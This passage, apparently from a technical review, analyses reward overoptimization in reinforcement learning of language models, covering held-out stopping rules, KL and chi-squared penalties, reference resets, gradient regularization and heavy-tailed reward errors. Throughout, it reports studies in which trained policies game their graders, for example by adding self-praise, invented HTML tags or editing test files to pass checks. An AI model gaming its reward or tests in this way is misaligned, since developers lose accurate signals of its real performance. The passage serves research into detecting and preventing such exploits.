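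The method is harder to apply to language models in practice because their states are all the texts they might have written so far, and nobody can list the occupancy measure over those. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples, but they expect this to take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Another participant in the discussion doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through a polytope at all.

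### Stopping language models by a held-out score

Developers of language models usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training, score each one on prompts kept out of training, and keep the best. The score may come from a benchmark, a model acting as judge, or human raters. This method needs no estimate of θ. Developers detect a fall only after it has begun, but they can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

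*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an automatic rule that ends a run after two consecutive falls in the held-out score. In the paper's simulator, 60% of the reinforcement learning runs overoptimized and the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99% of the bad runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the good ones. Stopping every run at the halfway point caught all the bad runs but cut short 64.5% of the good ones. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the bad runs. These results show that the rule copes with noise, but not how it performs when the held-out score is misleading, because the simulator assumed a sound one.

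The time available to react varies a great deal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), several models went from almost no exploits to frequent ones within 100 steps, which the researchers could see because they used the true reward only for monitoring, not for training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praising answers. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings and never began in the other two. Models found biases sooner when those biases went together with good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that compares early and late responses in the training logs to estimate when exploitation started. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that checked one step at a time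 missed three of the six cases.

A developer also can't rely on the stopping point from the last run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which half the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Onset varied even between runs with identical settings. When they used five real runs to predict the median onset of five repeats, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an error of 11.3% without any training of the larger model. They also used the simulator to choose an order of training tasks that delayed onset by 96.6%.

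Some signals for when to stop training don't require a second judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using a judge model to mark each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). At each checkpoint they sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those same answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has learned the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when a panel of three stronger judges gave its highest score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical detector of exploits to decide when to stop, and GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above one trained with a KL penalty.

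### When the held-out score shares the proxy's errors

Suppose that over some stretch of training the true reward falls by 1 point while the proxy's error grows by 3, so the proxy reward rises by 2. The score from a held-out judge with half the same error would also rise, by 0.5, and so give no reason to stop. With a quarter of the error, the judge's score would fall by 0.25, which might be too small to distinguish from noise.

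The extreme case is a held-out set of prompts graded by the training judge itself. *PragReST* (2026) selects checkpoints this way, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) supports the practice but acknowledges that it has no independent check of its judge. New prompts can reveal that a policy has memorized the old ones, but not that the judge is wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the judge's scores on held-out prompts peaked at or near the last checkpoint in both domains. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

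Adding more reward models helps only if their errors differ. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps of training. Several reward models had been trained on different parts of the data, yet the scores from all of them kept rising.

A better judge can also make errors that come from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained another medical policy with a strong judge, and its HealthBench score improved until the end of training. Three frontier models, grading with the rubric, rated the trained policy above the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they rated the original higher on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. HealthBench also grades by rubric, so a developer watching its scores would have seen no reason to stop.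 Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that even their panel may have some of the same failures as the judges it was checking.

Benchmarks graded by an unrelated model can have the same problem. The policy that Wang and colleagues trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards the same habits. Liu and colleagues' refusing policies got misleadingly high scores from both the Arena-Hard judge and the gold judge, so neither score would have shown that training should stop.

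Human ratings are a more independent signal, but they are slow and expensive, and hurried raters have blind spots of their own, as the copied summaries in OpenAI's early work showed. When raters have little time, it makes sense for them to check the responses that the judge accepts, because judges that use rubrics fail mostly by accepting bad answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) proposes such an audit for safety judges, in which people check responses that the judge passed with high confidence. In one example from late in training, the judge confidently passed a response whose human label was "harmful".

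## KL penalties when a program or a model does the grading

One reason for the KL penalty is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model. Much fine-tuning now uses verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic checker rather than a reward model. A program that compares two numbers does not extrapolate, so its errors need not grow as the policy moves further away. Several laboratories have dropped the penalty in this kind of training, while others have kept it.

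### Reasons for dropping the penalty and for keeping it

Most of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and reinforces each one according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. The original version includes a KL penalty, which technical reports often call the KL loss.

The Chinese company Z.ai left out the KL penalty when it trained its model to reason, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025). The report doesn't explain why, though it stresses how precise the rewards are in mathematics, coding and science. The Allen Institute for AI also removed the penalty, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), because this allows less restricted updates and, in its view, causes neither overoptimization nor unstable training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics problems that was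 trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of the project's two H100 GPUs.

*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), about a model for catalytic materials, keeps the KL penalty to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs", and reports that it makes training more stable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues say that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model also uses the penalty for stability.

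Not every training run goes as the Allen Institute's did. In some runs on mathematics problems, the training reward keeps rising late in training while accuracy on held-out problems collapses. *ARMOR* (2026) is a method for repairing such runs. The collapse can happen even with a perfect checker, because the checker grades only the problems in the training set.

Not every reward in these projects comes from a simple check. For instruction following, Z.ai combined fixed rules with a reward model and a model that writes critiques. It saw no clear evidence of exploits in roughly the first 1,000 steps and credited the mixture of graders.

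### The same problems with a checker and with a judge

Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of grading on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one set of runs, a program compared the final answer with the known one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was given the problem, the known answer and the policy's full response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that each policy answered correctly, whichever grader was used in training.

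| | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger policy ended up far worse than it began when it was trained with the judge and no KL penalty. The researchers noticed that policies trained without the penalty added many brackets and invented HTML tags to their answers, and the judge scored these answers highly even though it was given the correct answer. The penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger policy. It raised the smaller policy's score by 3.5 points, which is within the variation between runs.

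When a program did the grading, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. These results support using the penalty with model judges and dropping it with program checkers, as some laboratories do, but the evidence is limited. The figures for the larger policy come from single runs, and Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty coefficient for these experiments. They reused a cautious value, 0.05, from earlier work with reward models.

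A coefficient of 0.05 should make little difference at the optimum. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, and an extra 2 points at β = 0.05 multiplies a response's odds by exp(40), about 2 × 10¹⁷. At the penalized optimum, the model would therefore answer correctly almost every time on any problem that the reference model solves even occasionally. So the 8 lost points probably come from slower learning, and a longer run might recover them. One step on the judge's scale was worth half a point, which still multiplies the odds by exp(10), about 22,000. Where the judge scores an exploit above an honest answer, a penalty this weak may therefore only delay the exploit, and the 55.5% might fall further with longer training.

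The program's reward also had a weakness, because a response could earn 2 points for a correct answer and another 3 for its format, including exact tags and whitespace. Unregularized policies focused on the format points, which are easier to earn, sacrificing some accuracy. On MATH, a set of harder problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without regularization kept improving on the easiest group of questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000. In both cases, the policy raised its average reward by getting better at the parts that were already easy, without the program accepting any wrong answers.

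### Gradient regularization

The method in the last row of the table tries to keep the policy in regions where the reward is accurate, without limiting its distance from the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to occur at narrow peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a response with a bracket in the right place may fool a judge, while a slightly different response with the same meaning does not. Real quality should change little between nearly identical responses, so a proxy score that changes sharply between them is probably wrong.

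On a narrow peak, small changes to the policy's weights change the reward a great deal. The method therefore subtracts a second quantity from the average reward:

E[r(y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient, the direction and rate at which the average reward changes with the weights, and γ sets the strength of the term. To estimate how the gradient's size is changing, the training program computes the gradient, shifts the weights a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. The extra computation is cheap, since it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds when generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

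The gradient also grew when the unregularized policies began to exploit the judge, so its size might serve as a warning signal. A policy trained with gradient regularization and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did as well as one trained without gradient regularization by a 4-billion-parameter judge, in about the same total time.

The proof behind gradient regularization assumes that responses vary continuously and that the true reward never changes abruptly. Text violates the first assumption because it is discrete, and arithmetic largely violates the second because one wrong digit ruins an answer. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a proxy could be wrong over a broad, flat region. Gradient regularization would then favour that region and might even cause exploits, although they did not observe this. An example might be a judge that rewards a confident tone regardless of wording.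 The method doesn't limit how far the model moves or how much true reward it loses, so it cannot prevent exploits in the way a bound does, even if it performs well in tests.

### Moving the reference model

The reference model can also change during training. In a reference reset, the training program replaces it with a copy of the current policy, and the penalty measures distance from that copy until the next reset. *ProRL*, a 2025 project on long training runs for reasoning, used resets because the KL term eventually outweighed the reward and stopped progress.

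In theory, resets achieve nothing that a weaker penalty would not. Suppose training reaches the penalized optimum in every round. After the first round, the policy is proportional to ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where ρ is the original reference model. The second round multiplies this by exp(r(y)/β) again. After i rounds, therefore,

πᵢ(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(i · r(y)/β),

which is the optimum for a single penalty of strength β/i towards the original model.

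Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using OpenAI's gold-reward design. They tuned β separately for the fixed penalty and for resets every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
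| Fixed reference model | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models a great deal. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. The theory predicted the proxy reward fairly well. After about 1,200 steps, as the formula predicted, a run with resets at β = 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward as a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. But the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

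Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold score against KL divergence from the initial policy for the smaller Pythia model, and the runs with resets outscored those with any fixed KL coefficient they tried. Two policies at the same distance from the initial policy can therefore differ a good deal in true reward, depending on the path training took. This complicates OpenAI's finding that the gold score depends only on how far the policy has moved.

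A gradually weakening penalty does not explain the gain. When the researchers kept the original reference model and lowered β to β/i in round i, the policy did better than with a constant β but worse than with resets. They think the later part of each round matters most. At the start of a round, the gradient grows and the reward climbs quickly. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses. The reset then centres the penalty on this safer region. Longer rounds improved the results, as expected under this explanation, but required much more compute.

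Resets did less well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and graded the results. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with resets won 49.2% of its comparisons, versus 52.8% with a fixed penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. Across three repeats with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, resets lost to the fixed penalty twice and won only in the repeat with the most accurate reward model. This doesn't fit well with their purpose, which is to protect against inaccurate reward models.

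### What resets do to the limit on distance

A fixed reference model gives a guarantee that holds for any length of training. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R, and that the policy scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective. The reference model pays no penalty, and its average reward is at least 0. So the policy's average reward minus β · KL is also at least 0, and since its average reward is at most R,

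KL ≤ R/β.

With a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0.1, the policy can never be more than 10 nats away.

After a reset, the same argument limits only the distance from the new reference model. If each round reaches its optimum, the limit on distance from the original model after i rounds is i · R/β, which grows without bound. In the earlier three-answer example, a fixed penalty of β = 5 prevented the collapse in true reward. Five rounds at β = 5 are equivalent to one at β = 1, where true reward is already negative, and more rounds push the probability of the exploit towards 1. With resets, the penalty therefore only delays this failure, unless the developer also fixes the number of rounds.

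Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, recommend resets because they let the policy move further. They studied how training can lose good answers the model already gives. A basic policy-gradient update raises an answer's score inside the model in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, a decent answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and a poor answer has a reward of 0.3 and a probability of 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so the decent answer's score rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while the best answer's rises in proportion to only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because the decent answer is more common.

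Huang and colleagues proved that this kind of problem can become extreme by constructing a case in which the model gives the best answer at least one time in six before training. During training, the average reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best answer falls until it is exponentially small, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not avoid this at any strength. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the optimum, but a weak penalty has little effect until the probability of the best answer is already close to zero.

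With resets, the penalty can stay strong within each round while the policy still reaches the optimum through many small moves. For a simplified class of models, Huang and colleagues proved that the number of samples and steps this takes depends on how often the starting model gives the best answer. The optimum in these theorems is the maximum of the reward used in training. If that reward has exploits that outscore honest answers, the theorems guarantee that the policy will find the exploits.

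Some laboratories keep the KL penalty but reset its reference model during training. The method behind the Kimi models does this implicitly, according to Huang and colleagues, and DeepSeek has used explicit resets. With resets, the penalty can stabilize training from one round to the next, but it does not keep the final policy within a set distance of the original model.

### Equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds

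A pass-or-fail checker gives every accepted answer the same reward, so a wrong answer that slips through can tie with a correct one but never beat it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, worked out what this means for exploits, starting from the formula for the penalized optimum that Korbak and others had already studied. Dividing the formula for one answer, y, by the formula for another, y′, gives

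π(y)/π(y′) = [ρ(y)/ρ(y′)] · exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β ).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the odds between the answers are the same as in the reference model. Training then moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the relative probabilities of the accepted ones.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and an answer the checker rejects the other 60%. A quarter of its accepted answers are then exploits.

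| β | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected | Exploits among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 25% |
| Towards 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

The exploit and the correct answer both become two and a half times as common. True reward keeps rising as long as the accepted answers are better on average than the rejected ones. A stronger penalty would reduce the exploit and the correct answer in the same proportion, so it doesn't protect against the exploit in particular. The distance from the reference model is limited even without a penalty. The last row is only log(1/0.4), or 0.9 nats, away because the reference model already passed the check 40% of the time. This is the best theoretical argument for dropping the penalty when a program does the grading, but it assumes that training reaches the optimum in the formula.

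The share of accepted answers that are exploits can rise across a set of problems even if it stays the same on each one. Suppose the reference model passes an easy problem 90% of the time without exploits, and a hard one 10% of the time, using an exploit in half of those passes. Over both problems together, 5% of accepted answers are exploits. If training raises both pass rates to 100% without changing the exploit share on either problem, the combined share rises to 25%. A developer could easily mistake this for the policy learning to cheat. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the exploit share separately for each problem before averaging.

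The filter result does not apply to a judge that gives different scores to accepted answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general rule for the penalized optimum. Let g(y) be 1 when a response shows some behaviour, such as flattering the user, and 0 otherwise. In the notation used here, its frequency changes by

Cov( g(y), exp(r(y)/β) ) / E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where both the covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses. So a behaviour becomes more common if it tends to go with a high value of exp(r/β), even when it does nothing to earn the reward. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses when β is small. A habit that is harmless in typical responses but frequent in the few that the judge overrates can therefore spread.

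Another advantage of pass-or-fail grading is that a policy can't learn an exploit it never tries. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact line from a film. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably, while a model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned. But a policy can learn behaviour that the starting model almost never shows if the reward gives credit for partial progress. They were studying behaviour that the designers wanted, but the same should hold for exploits. A judge that gives a slightly higher mark to each step towards an exploit could lead the policy to one that the reference model would practically never have produced.

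### Wrong answers that many problems share

In real training, all prompts share the same weights, so an update for one problem also changes the probabilities of answers to others. Li and colleagues measured this effect in a network small enough that they could calculate every answer's probability exactly. It had about 100,000 parameters and learned the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers.

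For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong string. In some runs every problem had its own wrong string, and in others a group of problems, or all 64, shared the same one. The checker's error rate was the same in every run. Before reinforcement learning, the network gave the correct answer 44.1% of the time, and 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. If training only filtered out the answers the checker rejected, that 12.8% would not change.

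With a different wrong string for each problem, the exploit share fell from 12.8% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. With a single string for all 64 problems, the exploit share averaged 16.0% and accuracy 84.0%. That increase in the exploit share is within the margin of error, and individual runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. These runs used the smallest step size that brought the checker's reward close to its best, which is a cautious choice. Other settings gave much larger effects. The table shows the change in the exploit share, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Adam and plain gradient ascent are two rules for turning gradients into updates.

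| Training method and step size | Separate wrong strings | One string for all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| Plain gradient ascent, 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |

A simplified calculation explains the pattern. Let V be the policy's pass rate, assumed equal on all problems, and let u be the fraction of problems on which the checker accepts a particular wrong string. Where the checker accepts the string, it earns 1 − V more than average, so training pushes it up. Where the checker rejects it, it earns V less than average, so training pushes it down. Because the weights are shared, both pushes affect the string everywhere, and the total is proportional to

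u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V.

Training therefore makes a wrong string more likely when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the pass rate, and less likely otherwise. The pass rate rises as the policy improves, so a string can spread early in training and decline later. The full version of the formula gives more weight to problems on which the policy is likely to give the string. Even that version correctly predicted the direction of other problems' influence in only 70% of individual cases, and the effects it leaves out are about as large as the one it describes.

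To confirm that sharing one network was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems with the same wrong string then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 problems had the same string, the exploit share fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9%.

The researchers also added a KL penalty to the runs with separate wrong strings. As they raised β to 0.3, the exploit share returned to its reference value, as the filter result predicts, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Holding the share there made some loss unavoidable, because if about 13% of accepted answers are wrong, accuracy cannot exceed about 87% even when the policy passes every check. The penalty prevented a correction that training would otherwise have made. When training would amplify an exploit instead, the same pull towards the reference mixture protects against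 it, so a developer would need to know which case applies before deciding whether the penalty helps.

Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why earlier studies disagree. In *Countdown-Code*, where exploits spread rapidly, the policy could edit the file containing the tests, a trick that works on every problem. In Chuyifei Zhang's 2026 comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, trained models mostly produced wrong programs that the base model already produced, and each of those programs fooled the tests for one task. Nobody has yet measured u in either setting. The explanation remains a hypothesis for language models, because the multiplication network is very small and the researchers planted its exploits during earlier supervised training.

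It does suggest a different way to repair a checker. In a final experiment, the checker accepted two wrong strings for each problem, one shared by all 64 problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared string eliminates as many errors as removing all the specific ones, so the two repairs would score equally in an ordinary audit. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared string removed and 90.9% with the specific ones removed. At three times the step size, the gap grew to 38 points. The checker's reward was at least 97% in every case, so the training reward would not have revealed which repair the developer had chosen.

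## Heavy-tailed reward errors, and distances other than KL

A pass-or-fail checker can be wrong by at most one point, but a reward model's errors may have no such limit. The protection a KL penalty gives depends on how large the errors get. In the three-answer example, a penalty of β = 5 was safe when the exploit's proxy reward was 5 but useless when it was 50. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors that have no upper limit but become rarer as they grow, and found that the result depends on how quickly they become rarer.

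### Large gains at almost no divergence

Let F(t) be the probability that a response from the reference model has a reward above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if exp(at) · F(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. Extreme rewards then become rare more slowly than under any exponential tail. With the heavy tail F(t) = t⁻³, one response in a thousand scores above 10 and one in a million above 100. With the light tail F(t) = exp(−t), one response in 22,000 scores above 10 and about one in 10⁴³ above 100.

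Kwa and colleagues build a policy that differs from the reference model in one respect. It raises the probability of a reward above t from F(t) to, for example, 10/t, and keeps the responses on each side of t in their old proportions. The density ratio then has only two values, so the KL divergence is

KL = (10/t) · log[(10/t) / F(t)] + (1 − 10/t) · log[(1 − 10/t) / (1 − F(t))].

Each favoured response has a reward above t, so together they add at least (10/t) · t = 10 to the average reward. With the tail t⁻³ they add about 15, because responses above t have an average reward of 1.5t. This gain is about the same in every row of the table, but the distance from the reference model varies.

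| t | New probability of a reward above t | KL with tail t⁻³ (nats) | KL with tail exp(−t) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) · log(1/F(t)). With the exponential tail, log(1/F(t)) equals t, so the KL divergence stays near 10 nats. With the tail t⁻³, log(1/F(t)) is 3 log t, which grows far more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The gain in average reward has no limit. For example, raising the probability to 1,000,000/t at t = 10¹² adds 1.5 million to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.00007 nats. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum at any β, and the constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite.

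The policy in the table's last row behaves differently on only one response in 100,000, so its true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's value as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no true gain "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also prove that the result applies to language models, which write one token at a time, as long as the reward depends only on the finished text.

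### When errors are light-tailed

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward V plus an independent error X, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalized optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). The first factor raises the average of V by 1/β, and the second raises the average of X by the same amount. At β = 0.1, the true reward and the error both average 10, and the policy is 100 nats from the reference model. As β falls toward 0, the average true reward grows without limit.

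Kwa and colleagues state this result for any light-tailed error that is independent of a light-tailed, unbounded true reward, but it needs the slightly stronger condition that both tails are lighter than every exponential. If the error has the tail exp(−t), a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, and larger gains require proportionally more. When β is below 1, the policy can therefore always raise the penalized objective by increasing the error.

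The same contrast appears when a developer keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as best-of-n roughly does. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a much lighter tail, a very high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses then falls back to the average over all responses. If the errors are independent of the true reward and their tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true reward of the kept responses instead rises without limit.

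Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it often fail. In one of the paper's examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A proxy reward of 10 then almost always comes from an ordinary response with a large error, since that takes an error of about five standard deviations and a truly excellent response would be ten standard deviations out. As the threshold rises, the true reward levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a large error still favours the upper end of the range.)

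### How heavy the tails are in practice

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens included an outlier, which left it unclear whether they were heavy-tailed. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel a heavy-tailed true reward.

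Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, though any search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

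If errors are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must have caused the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is dependence between the error and the true reward, since features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make a response worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

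The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the bad policies it proves exist. A learning algorithm would have to discover responses that the reference model gives at most once in 10¹² samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, possibly with some gain in true reward. They are more worried about training at a fixed KL target, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did, because a policy can then keep raising its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme. Once those exploits supply most of the proxy reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces it relatively little and leaves more of the allowed KL divergence for exploits.

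A bounded reward removes the problem. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy within 0.02 nats of the reference model can gain more than 0.1 in expected reward. Developers can clip the reward directly or limit the labels from which the reward model learns. Bounding the reward works less well when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would ignore the largest profits and losses if its designers clipped them. A bound also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization, which happened in the three-answer example even though no reward was above 5.

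### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence charges so little for the policies in the table because it uses the logarithm of the density ratio. At t = 10,000, the favoured responses are a billion times as probable as before. The logarithm of a billion is only 20.7, and it counts for one response in a thousand. Chi-squared divergence omits the logarithm:

χ²(π, ρ) = Σ π(y)² / ρ(y) − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared density ratio over the reference model's responses, minus 1, or equivalently the average density ratio over the policy's responses, minus 1. In the heavy-tailed example it is about (10/t)² / t⁻³ = 100t, which is 1,000,000 at t = 10,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000. It therefore grows as the exploit becomes more extreme, whereas KL shrinks.

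Chi-squared divergence limits how much any reward can change. Let r̄ be the reference model's average reward. Since the probabilities of both policies add up to 1, subtracting r̄ from every reward makes no difference to the gain:

E_π[r] − E_ρ[r] = Σ (π(y) − ρ(y)) · (r(y) − r̄) = Σ [(π(y) − ρ(y)) / √ρ(y)] · [√ρ(y) · (r(y) − r̄)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. The squares of the first bracket add up to χ², and those of the second add up to the variance of the reward under the reference model. So

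|E_π[r] − E_ρ[r]| ≤ σ · √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward on the reference model's responses.

If rewards under the reference model are never below 1 and exceed t with probability t⁻³, their variance is 0.75, so a policy with a χ² divergence of 1 from the reference can raise expected reward by at most 0.87. Exploiting only extreme rewards adds much less. Such a policy can raise the probability of a reward above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, which adds 0.015 to expected reward.

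The bound also limits the distance from the reference model under a penalty of β · χ², much as KL ≤ R/β did under a KL penalty. If a policy does at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective, its reward gain is at least β · χ². The bound limits that gain to at most σ√χ², so χ² ≤ (σ/β)² however long training runs.

All of this requires a finite variance. With the heavier tail t⁻¹·⁵, the average reward is finite but the variance is not. A policy with χ² = 1 can then gain 30 at t = 10,000 and 300 at t = 100,000,000, and the gain keeps growing with t. Chi-squared divergence therefore prevents the failure for a wider class of errors than KL does, but not for every heavy tail.

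### The three-answer example with a different penalty

A chi-squared penalty also helps with milder errors. Suppose the policy maximizes average proxy reward minus (β/2) · χ². Moving a little probability to a response gains r(y) and costs β · π(y)/ρ(y). At the optimum, the difference between the two has the same value τ for every response that the policy still gives, so

π(y)/ρ(y) = (r(y) − τ) / β,

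or zero where that would be negative. The density ratio now grows in a straight line with the proxy reward, where under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The table applies this to the three-answer example, with its proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5 and true rewards of 0, 1 and −1.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
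| 5 | 0.652 | 0.328 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.481 | 0.057 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 0.34 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.147 | 1.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

True reward reaches 0.71, compared with about 0.305 at the best setting of the KL penalty. The policy at β = 0.34 is 1.3 nats from the reference model, and a KL-penalized policy at that distance has a negative true reward. So the advantage here does not come from staying closer to the reference model. The collapse still happens if the penalty is too weak.

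Until some answer's probability reaches zero, the density ratio is 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β, and true reward is therefore

0.28 + Cov(proxy reward, true reward)/β,

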